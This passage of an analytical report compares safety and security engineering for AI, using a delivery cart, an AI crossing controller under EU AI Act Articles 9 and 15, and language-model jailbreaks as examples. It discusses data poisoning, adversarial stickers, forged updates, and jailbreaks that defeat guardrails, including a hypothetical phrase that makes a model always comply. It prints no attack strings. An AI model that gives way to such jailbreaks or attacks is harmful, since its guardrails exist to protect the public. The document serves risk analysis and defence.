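The third scale, controllability, fits the cart badly, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* calls it "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. Still, there is some precedent for using it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) expects controllability to rise generally to C3 once the vehicle drives itself. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies the whole procedure to an unmanned vehicle that shields roadworks on motorway hard shoulders.

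The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the numbers gives the same answer:

2 + 4 + 3 = 9

A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. The cart's braking is therefore ASIL C. With an attendant on board who could easily brake (C1), the total would be 7 and the level A. Removing the attendant therefore raises the requirement by two levels, even if the machinery stays the same.

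Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, the top-level requirement from which engineers derive the rest, according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020). The safety goal for the cart is "The cart shall brake in time for any pedestrian in its path."

### A broken cable and a dark coat

The cart can miss this goal because a camera cable breaks, or because the network overlooks a dark coat at dusk. The broken cable is a fault, as is a programming error in the brake controller, and ISO 26262 covers both. Overlooking the coat is a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis, does not address how well a system performs when it is working normally. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that performance.

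The first safety requirement covers faults: "If the controller receives no valid camera image for 0.3 seconds, it shall apply the brakes, and the cart shall stand still within 5 metres." The stopping distance includes the half second before the cart starts to slow, because the brakes can take another 0.2 seconds to engage. Engineers can test this by unplugging the camera, freezing its picture and corrupting its data while the cart is moving at full speed. ASIL C determines how rigorously they must develop and check the function.

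The second deals with performance: "The network shall detect a pedestrian in the cart's path before the distance falls below 6 metres in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters." It applies to pedestrians who are visible from 10 metres, because the lower speed limit protects those who appear later. The 6 metres include a 1-metre margin.

The requirement is set per encounter because a per-image miss rate would be misleading. SMIRK's recognition component may miss pedestrians within 50 metres at a rate of up to 7%, and the camera takes about ten pictures between 10 and 6 metres. A coat that causes the network to miss someone in one picture will probably cause it to miss them in the next nine too. The chance of missing the same person ten times in a row is therefore probably far higher than the three in a trillion that a 7% miss rate would give if the pictures were independent. Borg and colleagues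 limit such runs with a further requirement on sequences of five images.

Their limit on false alarms, 0.1% per image, would not suit the cart either, because at ten images a second it would permit a false alarm every 100 seconds. The limit is acceptable for SMIRK because its network examines an image only when the radar has already reported an object less than four seconds from collision, whereas the cart's network runs all the time.

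*Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that, for performance limits, ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. ISO 21448 adds a search for the conditions that trigger a failure. Once the engineers know that dark coats at dusk cause misses, they can change the cart, for example by lowering its speed at dusk, and verify the change. They must then look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of and estimate how likely the cart is to encounter one.

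### What machine learning needs in addition

A requirement for the network gives little direction to the people who collect its training pictures. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), therefore adds a method for deriving AI safety requirements, a life cycle for datasets, and guidance on arguing that the AI is safe enough. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) found this document and ISO 26262 sufficient for a network that estimates a battery's charge, because it has no complex sensors. The cart also needs ISO 21448 because it has a camera.

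*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the method's inputs, which include the requirements that engineers have allocated to the AI, a definition of what the AI may encounter, and weaknesses that appear in operation. For the cart, the detection requirement would lead to data requirements, such as including pictures of people in dark clothing at dusk, wheelchair users, and children half hidden by parked cars. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK, one of which is that every pedestrian in the data must have a correct label. They also used different simulated people for training and for the final test, and the only child figure did not appear until the final test.

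ISO leaves hazard analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800 and treats it as work for the vehicle as a whole. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's tolerable risk down into error rates for the AI, which is not the case for cars that drive themselves part of the time. For the cart, somebody would have to justify the figure of 999 in 1,000. Suppose that once every ten days a cart meets a person whom it will hit unless it brakes, and that the camera and the laser scanner both miss about 5 people in 100,000, as in the earlier calculation with shared causes. A fleet of 1,000 carts would then have:

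0.1 × 0.00005 × 1,000 × 365 ≈ 1.8 collisions a year

If 1.8 is too many, the detection requirement must be stricter, or the cart slower. No standard for the network can settle that.

### Assets, damage and threats

The security team starts with what is worth protecting. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) defines cybersecurity as a condition in which assets are "sufficiently protected". Unlike the general definitions of security, this one includes a threshold. The cart's assets include the braking software, the network's weights, the key that signs updates, and the training pictures with their labels.

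A damage scenario describes a bad outcome for a road user, such as "A cart drives into a pedestrian without braking." A threat scenario describes how somebody could cause that outcome by compromising an asset, for example "An attacker sends the cart a forged update that switches off the brakes." The safety team's hazardous event and the security team's damage scenario describe the same collision, and only the threat scenario mentions an attacker.

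Threat analysis rates the damage's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). ISO/SAE's only normative reference, a document that users need to apply the standard, is the part of ISO 26262 that contains the severity classes. Even so, the security team should not reuse the S2 rating, which the safety team chose because the cart travels at no more than 15 km/h. Software enforces that limit, and the forged update could remove it. The security team therefore rates the safety impact as severe, and should tell the safety team why.

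### How feasible is the attack?

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but one of its three examples adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack needs. More points mean a harder attack. Suppose that the cart's updates carry only a checksum, and that an expert (6 points) with some restricted information (3) could forge one within a month (4), at any time (0), on an ordinary computer (0):

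6 + 3 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 13

A total of 13 or less counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. The team then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Severe impact with high feasibility gives 5, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). If the team had kept the milder impact rating of "major", the value would be 4, as in a worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020).

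Changing one estimate can change the risk value sharply. If the team thinks the expert would need three months, the score for time rises from 4 to 17, the total becomes 26 and the risk falls from 5 to 2. Breier and Hou point out that the first attacker may need months of work, while a follower needs only the published instructions. A risk of 2 can therefore become a 5 when somebody publishes the method. A simpler example in the standard rates an attack only by how the attacker reaches the system, and gives every attack that requires physical access a very low rating. That includes an attack by a thief who opens the cart and finds an unprotected maintenance port. The team should record the reasons for its scores, since the final number doesn't show which estimate produced it.

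### Two security requirements

Because the risk is high, updates need their own requirement: "The cart shall install and start only software that carries the maker's valid digital signature and is no older than the version it replaces." A digital signature works like the message authentication code described earlier, except that the cart holds only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. The requirement rules out older versions because one with a known flaw still has a valid signature. For evidence, testers try to install altered, unsigned and outdated software by every route, including the maintenance port. Penetration testers then look for a way past the check.

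The training data needs separate protection because the signature check catches only changes made after signing. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) performed a hazard analysis and a threat analysis of the same camera system. They rated training data poisoning high in both impact and feasibility. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements, and feasibility in particular depends on who can add pictures to a company's dataset.

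The cart's second security requirement is "The training program shall use only pictures and labels that match a signed inventory, and adding to the inventory shall require two people's approval." The inventory stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. To test the requirement, an engineer changes one label and checks that training does not start. An auditor also compares the approvals with the files used in each release.

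The two approvers can still let a poisoned picture through. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If an attacker has changed only 0.1%, the same check has a 74% chance of finding none. Random checks are good at finding careless labelling, which SMIRK's data requirement also covers, but an attacker can keep planted errors rare, so the team also needs to limit who may supply pictures.

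It isn't obvious whose job that is. ISO/SAE 21434 excludes back-end servers, where the cart's training pictures are stored. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the quality of the data, but a safety engineer who follows it doesn't run the company's access controls. The data requirement therefore needs a named owner more than the other three do.

| Requirement | Source of risk | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
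| Safety: brake within 0.3 seconds of losing valid images, and stand still within 5 metres | broken camera or cable, software fault | tests with deliberately induced faults; development records for ASIL C | brake controller team |
| Safety: detect a pedestrian before the distance falls below 6 metres in 999 of 1,000 encounters | limits of the trained network | 3,000 representative encounters without a miss; search for unknown conditions | perception team |
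| Security: install and start only signed software that is not outdated | forged or outdated update | rejected test packages; penetration test | vehicle security team |
| Security: train only on data that matches a signed inventory with two approvals | planted or altered pictures and labels | altered-label test; audit of approvals | data platform team |

### What a failed signature check does to the braking claim

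Suppose version 12 of the software passes the 3,000 encounters. That result applies to the carts on the street only while they run version 12. The signature requirement, which is part of the security environment, is meant to ensure that they do.

If a researcher finds a way past the signature check, the claim that the carts detect 999 of 1,000 pedestrians is no longer supported, even if nobody has used the flaw. Next to the detection requirement, the safety case should state that it depends on the signature check and add: "If the signature check is in doubt, limit the fleet to 5 km/h or keep it in the depot until the maker has confirmed each cart's software." The company must be able to confirm the speed limit without trusting the software in doubt, for example through a separate limiter on the motor. Otherwise, the only safe choice is to keep the carts in the depot.

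The signing requirement also depends on the safety tests. A valid signature proves who released the software, not that it detects pedestrians. If the maker retrains the network and signs version 13 without repeating the encounters, every cart will accept it, and the braking claim will fail even without an attack. The maker should therefore allow its signing key to be used only on versions with a complete test record. The security team guards the key, and the safety assessor decides when it may be used.

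### The altered stop sign

The same camera reads stop signs, and the team wants the cart to tolerate altered ones. A safety engineer might write, "The cart shall recognise at least 99.5% of the stop signs on its routes in their existing condition, including dirty, faded and stickered signs." If the network reads 600 randomly chosen signs from those routes without an error, the engineer can claim with about 95% confidence that it meets this requirement.

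A security engineer might write: "An attacker who covers up to a tenth of a stop sign, has a copy of the network and prepares for two weeks shall not make the cart miss the sign in more than 1 of 20 approaches." Testers act as the attacker by searching for the sticker that works best, putting it on a sign on a closed track and driving the cart towards it. A random sample of signs would be useless for this test, because an attacker deliberately looks for the rare case in which the network fails.

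The same network can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose 4% of the signs have stickers, and the network misreads 5% of those and 0.1% of the rest:

0.04 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003

A network that makes 3 errors in 1,000 meets a safety requirement that permits 5. But if a sticker in one position makes it misread signs nearly every time, an attacker can use that position at the busiest junction. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) found that a plain black or white sticker in the right place could make a research network misread street signs with high confidence. Conversely, a network that resists every sticker may still fail to read a sign that the sun has faded.

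The standards divide the problem by cause. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and the text of an approved new ISO project keeps both exclusions. A band's sticker that happens to confuse the network therefore belongs to the safety version, unless someone put it there to cause a crash, in which case it belongs to the security version. An investigator may never learn why it was put there. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patterns that look like logos or street art but are recognized as traffic signs. They also fooled the systems in production cars from two brands. Such a pattern could be on a T-shirt, so a requirement that covers only altered signs would miss it.

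Pavlitska and colleagues include deliberate attacks on the network's robustness in both analyses, which makes sure that somebody considers them. But the hazard analysis needs an exposure rating, and that is hard to assign to an attack. The team can count how many signs on its routes have stickers, but it can't count how many times people will try to cause a crash.

The team should write both versions, because they need different tests and passing one is no evidence of passing the other. Giving the cart a map of the junctions with stop signs could help with both, since it could then stop at each one whatever the camera detects. But the map, like the software, arrives over the air, so the signature requirement has to cover it too.

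## How do AI laws and AI standards place the two?

Standards such as ISO 26262 are largely voluntary, but the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) is binding law. It requires the AI systems it classes as high-risk to be both safe and secure, and sets out the two requirements in separate articles. Neither article applies directly to a road vehicle such as the delivery cart. EU vehicle laws will include corresponding requirements "in due course", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July.

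Suppose the city buys an AI crossing controller for a junction on the cart's route. The controller watches pedestrians through a camera and keeps the cars' light red until everybody is across. The Act classes AI safety components in road traffic management as high-risk, so the provider (the company that develops the controller and sells it under its own name) must meet both articles.

### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

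Article 9, on risk management, contains the main safety requirement. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Design changes take priority over other measures, much as in ISO/IEC's safety guide. The provider must also set metrics and probabilistic thresholds and then test the system against them. For the crossing controller, one risk is that the camera overlooks a wheelchair user and the cars get a green light while she is still on the road. If it overlooks wheelchair users more often than other people, it may also discriminate against them, a kind of harm that ISO/IEC's definition leaves out.

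Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, though it doesn't mention attackers, and the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whatever the cause. A provider who expects vandals at the crossing should therefore include them in its risk assessment.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The official text (European Commission, *Article 15*) separates failures by cause. Paragraph 4 covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. It suggests redundancy as a remedy, including backup and fail-safe plans. If low sun blinds the controller's camera, a second sensor could take over, or the cars' light could stay red.

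Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

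This resembles the division between accident and malice, but paragraph 5 requires only an attempt to alter the system, not an intention to hurt anyone. A resident who tapes over the controller's camera to stop the long red lights falls under paragraph 5, even though she means no harm. A teenager who puts a band's sticker on the same camera isn't trying to change what the controller does, so the sticker probably falls under paragraph 4.

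The list in paragraph 5 covers two cases that the paragraph's opening sentence seems to exclude. An employee of the provider who plants mislabelled pictures is hardly a third party, but the list includes attacks on training data without specifying who carries them out. Copying the network's weights doesn't alter the controller's outputs, but it is a confidentiality attack, which the list also includes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 15 as concerned with how systems behave under interference, not with theft or copying of the model. This description fits the opening sentence better than it fits the list.

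The two paragraphs also differ in how much they demand. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while the measures against attackers must suit the circumstances and the risks. Neither requirement sets a level that an engineer could test. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". That provision doesn't mention cybersecurity, perhaps because resisting one attack is little evidence that a system will resist the next.

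### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the EU postponed Articles 9 and 15, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. For systems such as the crossing controller, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU kept the wording of both articles but changed some related rules.

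A rule recently added to the AI Act makes the line between robustness and cybersecurity more important. A high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. The rule previously appeared only in the Cyber Resilience Act. It doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider has to decide which failures belong to which category before it knows what evidence it needs.

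The Commission may also limit the use of Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own laws give equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", and it must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. The equivalence test doesn't mention secrecy, so a product law might meet it without protecting a model's weights. However, a second condition forbids any reduction in the AI Act's overall level of protection, which may prevent this.

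If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, that unit and later units of the same model are exempt until the design changes significantly. A provider may therefore hesitate to retrain a network that is easy to fool, because retraining could end the exemption. This adds a legal incentive to freeze a design, which already conflicts with the need to patch it. The city's controller can't stay exempt indefinitely, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

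The amendment also revised the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A recital (an explanatory passage without binding force) in the original Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The definition and the recital are hard to reconcile for an AI program that looks for intruders on the traffic-light network. The recital excludes the program, but if the program misses an intruder, the intruder could turn every light green. The definition should prevail because it is binding.

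### The drafts on risk and on cybersecurity

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have drafted prEN 18228 on risk management for Article 9 and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity for Article 15(5).

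The cybersecurity and risk management drafts both entered enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027 for cybersecurity and 30 March 2027 for risk management. The German comment period for the cybersecurity draft ended on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). To speed up the work, the European bodies have allowed drafts that pass enquiry to skip the usual formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments are then left for the next version, so any mismatch between the two documents could remain in the first edition.

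The draft risk management standard prEN 18228, whose text appears in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, takes its definition of a hazard from ISO/IEC Guide 51 and adds that cyber threats "can be hazards". The draft machinery standard EN 50742, discussed earlier, has almost the opposite rule, that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". The difference makes sense given what each draft means by harm. A machine injures people through moving parts, heat or electricity, which are present before any attack. prEN 18228 also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, and gives the example of someone accessing personal information without consent. An intruder who copies the controller's video of pedestrians causes that harm directly, without any dangerous machinery.

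Risk management under prEN 18228 covers theft of data about people, but usually not theft of the network's weights, because the draft doesn't cover risks to organisations. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. Foreseeable misuse under the draft can be intentional, so a provider can't leave out all deliberate acts on the grounds that they concern security.

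A note in the draft standard explains that product safety standards define safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, but that the draft uses the word to mean protection from harm caused by using the AI system. This second definition doesn't include a threshold for risk. The draft instead requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and sell similar crossing controllers with different limits on missed pedestrians.

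The cybersecurity draft, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, provides methods for finding vulnerabilities, threats and cybersecurity risks, which the provider can then consider in the overall risk management process without creating a second one. It has a clause for each pairing of the five kinds of problem listed in Article 15(5) with the five kinds of measure, 25 in all. Testers must also work with stated assumptions about what the attacker knows.

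The results don't fit directly into the risk process, because the draft measures cybersecurity risk by the size and probability of "loss or disruption". Its notes refer to confidentiality, integrity, availability and harm to an organisation. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attack would black out the crossing's signals for a day. It has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost €200,000 in disruption, but police would direct the traffic and few people would be in danger. Another would make the controller overlook pedestrians in yellow jackets. It has a 2% chance and would cause €1,000 of disruption before someone noticed. The expected losses are:

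0.1 × €200,000 = €20,000 a year

0.02 × €1,000 = €20 a year

The blackout is a thousand times worse by this measure, but only the other attack could kill somebody. The security team has to tell the risk team what each attack would do to pedestrians, and an expected loss in euros doesn't show that. One draft has a clause on linking cybersecurity risks to the system's other risk controls, but neither draft lists the other as a normative reference, so a provider could follow one without reading the other.

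prEN 18282 also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protection of ordinary servers and networks, which it treats as the subject of other standards. An intruder who replaces the controller's software through an unprotected maintenance port may not need any AI technique at all. A provider could defend the network against every kind of poisoned picture and still leave that port open.

### A security requirement in a safety law

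Suppose the cart's maker also builds a smaller version that carries parcels inside a warehouse. That version counts as a machine under the EU's machinery law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from January 2027. One of the law's essential health and safety requirements is "protection against corruption". Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software. A separate requirement is that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazardous situation.

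The corruption clause applies whether or not the corruption was intentional. If a braking parameter is changed, the maker doesn't need to know whether a faulty memory chip or a dismissed employee changed it. But the clause protects only what matters for health and safety, so it doesn't cover a competitor copying the warehouse cart's weights.

The 2026 amendment takes this arrangement further by moving machinery to the list of products to which the AI Act's technical obligations don't apply directly. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the health and safety annex of the machinery law. These must reflect Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, among others, and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks in Europe, describes this as prioritising a sector-specific approach. Article 15's cybersecurity requirements will then reappear as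 health and safety requirements, and the Commission will have to decide whether these should cover confidentiality attacks that endanger nobody.

### International documents

ISO/IEC's international committee on AI also treated attacks as a safety concern in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment within limits, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Its chapter on risk factors includes "resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", alongside explainability, changes in the environment and hardware problems.

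An engineer reading TR 5469 for safety learns, without needing a second document, that malicious inputs can make a network fail. But the report's annexes relate its methods to IEC 61508 and a standard on AI life cycles, not to the IEC 62443 security series, and the engineer still needs security specialists to work out who could send such inputs. The report is clearer about risk than TR 24028 because it defines functional safety risk, which is based on harm, separately from organisational risk, which is based on objectives.

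The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series succeeds TR 5469, which describes methods. One part of the new series is meant to set requirements, and the others give guidance and examples. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 already relies on the series for some AI software.

Security has its own international documents. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when the European cybersecurity draft used its definitions of data poisoning and model theft. ETSI's standard EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on testing how well AI resists attack, describes the standard as thirteen principles across five phases of the life cycle. One principle concerns human responsibility for AI systems. A safety engineer would also expect this in a safety standard, because someone who can halt a misbehaving controller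 can do so whether a fault or an intruder caused the problem.

An older approach puts both subjects under one heading. In 2023, Maximilian Poretschkin and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published an English version of their catalogue for assessing AI. Its "safety and security" dimension covers functional safety in one part and integrity and availability in the other. The German original uses *Sicherheit*, which means both safety and security. The combined heading still leaves out part of what most engineers would call security, because the catalogue puts robustness under reliability and the protection of business secrets under data protection.

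### What each arrangement makes easy to miss

The texts place the same four failures differently. The last column treats the AI system as part of a machine.

| Event | AI Act | European drafts | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun blinds the camera | Articles 9 and 15(4) | prEN 18228; the part on robustness is still to come | general requirements for safe control systems |
| A vandal adds a pattern that makes the network overlook people | Articles 9 and 15(5) | prEN 18228 and prEN 18282 | control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts |
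| An intruder replaces the software through a maintenance port | Articles 9 and 15(5) | prEN 18228; other standards for conventional security | protection against corruption |
| A competitor copies the weights | Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 | no specific requirement, as nobody is in danger |

Separate documents let each profession write in its own terms and revise its work at its own pace, which matters for security. The drawback is that readers need the risk draft to learn which attacks on the crossing could kill someone and the cybersecurity draft to learn how those attacks are carried out.

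Separate clauses in one law reduce this problem because the same provider has to answer for both, but they create another when nobody knows the cause of a failure. Suppose the controller overlooks a pedestrian and investigators find a smear on the lens that could be dirt or could have been put there deliberately. The provider might argue that the weakness falls under paragraph 5 even though paragraph 4 already required the provider to fix it, or the reverse. Article 9 helps because it covers the risk to the pedestrian whatever the cause.

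Theft and privacy are easy to overlook when security is a clause in a safety law. When safety and security are two parts under one heading, an assessor who gives a single overall result for both can hide poor protection against intruders if the system has an excellent emergency stop.

The AI Act's arrangement comes closest to separating the two questions suggested earlier, whether the risk is tolerable and whether the system withstands attack. It works only if the provider feeds the results of Article 15(5) back into the Article 9 risk assessment. The drafts encourage this but leave much of the method to the provider.

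### Robustness between the two

Robustness is hard to classify as either a safety or a security requirement. Broadly, it means that a system keeps performing well when conditions change. A faded road marking and a sticker designed to mislead the system can both test its robustness, so safety and security specialists each have reason to claim the problem, or to assume that the other group has dealt with it.

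*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI Act underspecifies "robustness". It cites a technical report on neural networks that defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No camera-based system could literally meet that definition. The crossing controller, for example, will fail if someone paints over the lens. The paper recommends specifying what has to stay stable and which disturbances it has to withstand. For the controller, the rate of missed pedestrians matters more than the rate of false alarms, because a false alarm only keeps cars waiting. The disturbances would include rain, glare and tape. An epidemiologist's forecasting model, by contrast, may have little need to resist attackers.

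Researchers commonly divide robustness into natural robustness, against disturbances that arise by themselves, and adversarial robustness, against inputs designed to mislead the system. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 make roughly the same division, but only paragraph 4 uses the word "robustness". *Regulating AI Agents*, however, uses the word for resistance to deliberate interference when it discusses Article 15, and covers natural robustness elsewhere. Two teams could therefore both promise "robustness under Article 15" and test for different things. Robustness and cybersecurity are easy to confuse because, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, both demand resilience against disruptions to performance.

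The European cybersecurity draft also blurs the line between safety and security, because its definition of an adversarial example doesn't mention intent. It defines one as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A splash of mud that makes the controller overlook a child would qualify, although nobody attacked. A note adds that adversarial *attacks* involve carefully crafting or selecting such inputs, so the draft can still exclude the mud from its threats. However, the engineers may need to make the same change to the network whether the cause is mud or an attack.

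Safety methods can also make it too easy to exclude adversarial attacks. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a method for assuring the safety of autonomous systems, using a detector that finds railway tracks as its example. The method sensibly divides lack of robustness into attacks and natural variation. However, it allows engineers to argue that adversarial robustness isn't relevant to their use, provided that a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application approves. The team isn't required to have security expertise, so it may lack the knowledge to judge whether someone would attack the detector.

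In Europe, work on a standard for robustness is also behind work on the other subjects. Part 2 of the planned EN 18229 series originally covered accuracy and robustness, and it still has that title in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). But the abstract there describes transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also lists Part 2 under transparency. Robustness now has its own Part 5, which began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Accuracy became Part 4 on the same day. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide to robustness for use in the meantime, but the guide refers readers to Part 2 under its old title.

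The drafters of Part 5 have just under sixteen months before Article 15 applies to the crossing controller. They must decide whether their tests will include stickers designed to fool the controller as well as dirt and glare. If so, the provider may face two standards with different pass marks for the same attack. If they leave the stickers to prEN 18282, the provider will need both sets of results before it can tell the city how often the controller is likely to miss someone.

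## Does the division hold for general-purpose AI models?

The crossing controller does one job at one junction, so its provider can work out what might go wrong there and who might want to cause a failure. A general-purpose AI model can do many different jobs. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from huge amounts of text and can respond to almost anything a person types, including requests to draft a letter, write software or explain a chemical reaction. Other companies also build these models into products that the developer never sees.

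### A model without a fixed use

ISO/IEC's procedure for reducing risk starts by identifying the users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. For a general-purpose model, these steps yield very little information, because anyone with an account can be a user and the intended use covers nearly any request. For example, an answer about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed protects a parent tidying a cupboard but also helps a poisoner, and both may ask in the same words. An engineer can estimate how often a cart will fail to detect a pedestrian and how badly she will be hurt, but the risk of this answer depends on who reads it.

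The lists become possible again once somebody decides what the model will be used for. Suppose the delivery company builds a customer-service agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do next and uses software tools to do it. The agent can only look up parcels, redirect a cart and pay refunds, so the company can list what could go wrong with each ability. The agent might give a customer's address to a stranger, send a cart to the wrong house or refund the wrong person, and each could happen by mistake or because someone tricked the agent. The developer of the underlying model can't write this list, because it doesn't know whether a buyer will connect the model to parcel records or hospital records.

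### The authorised user

Many security measures separate the people who may use a system from those who may not. But people who misuse a chatbot have often signed up, paid and logged in like other users, so stronger passwords wouldn't stop them. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons.

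The working definition of security used so far can still cover general-purpose models, because it refers to unauthorised acts rather than unauthorised people. A bank clerk, for example, may open customers' accounts, but not to look up a neighbour's balance out of curiosity. A chatbot's terms of use similarly forbid some uses by people who are allowed to use it. These terms are harder to enforce, because the bank can check whether the clerk had a reason to open the account, whereas the chatbot's provider often has only the user's words to judge by.

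Safety engineers can also treat the same misuse as their responsibility, because it is reasonably foreseeable that some people will ask a chatbot for help with crimes. So a provider can't leave the problem to its security team on the grounds that the user had bad intentions.

### The jailbreak

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check what users send and what the model replies. These safeguards are often called guardrails. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past them.

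Whether this is a safety failure or a security failure was already in dispute when Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, proposed a framework for comparing the two fields. They separate the aims by direction, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, but limit security to harm from malicious outsiders. The two aims meet in a chain of events:

an attacker defeats a protection → the system behaves abnormally → people or property suffer harm

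The chain starts with a security failure and ends with a harm that safety is meant to prevent. Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition for safety, but they also note that a security failure does not always lead to harm. If a jailbreak only gets the delivery company's agent to write a rude poem, the attacker has defeated a protection but harmed no one.

Critics of jailbreak research similarly argued that a jailbroken model might explain how to build a bomb, but too naively to be of practical use. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the answer is useless. In security terms, the attacker has violated the system's integrity, which is its ability to do its intended job without unauthorised manipulation. Qi and colleagues add that studying attacks on guardrails separately from the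 consequences of those attacks prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers could do more damage.

The second part of this reply is stronger than the first. A guardrail's value depends mainly on what the model could do without it, since few people would spend much money protecting one that would never prevent any harm. The critics' objection was about the models of the time and weakens as models improve. The blocked accounts suggest that at least one developer no longer considers such help harmless.

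The two separate questions suggested earlier also apply to jailbreaks. Every successful jailbreak is a security failure, but whether the risk of harm is tolerable depends on what the model can do, how many people would misuse it and what other obstacles they would face.

### Average cases and worst cases

Qi and colleagues also compare how the two fields measure success. Safety training typically starts from a large collection of harmful requests and reduces how often the model complies with them. Security researchers assume that an attacker will search for the request that works best. If L(x) is the damage that results from an input x, the two aims are:

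safety: minimise the average of L(x) over the inputs in the collection

security: minimise the largest L(x) over all inputs an attacker could send

A model can do well on either safety or security and badly on the other. Suppose model A complies with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests from a standard collection, but adding one odd phrase to a request makes it comply every time. Model B complies with 1 in 100, and no phrase raises its rate above 1 in 50. Model A complies a tenth as often on the standard requests, but it offers no protection once someone posts the phrase online.

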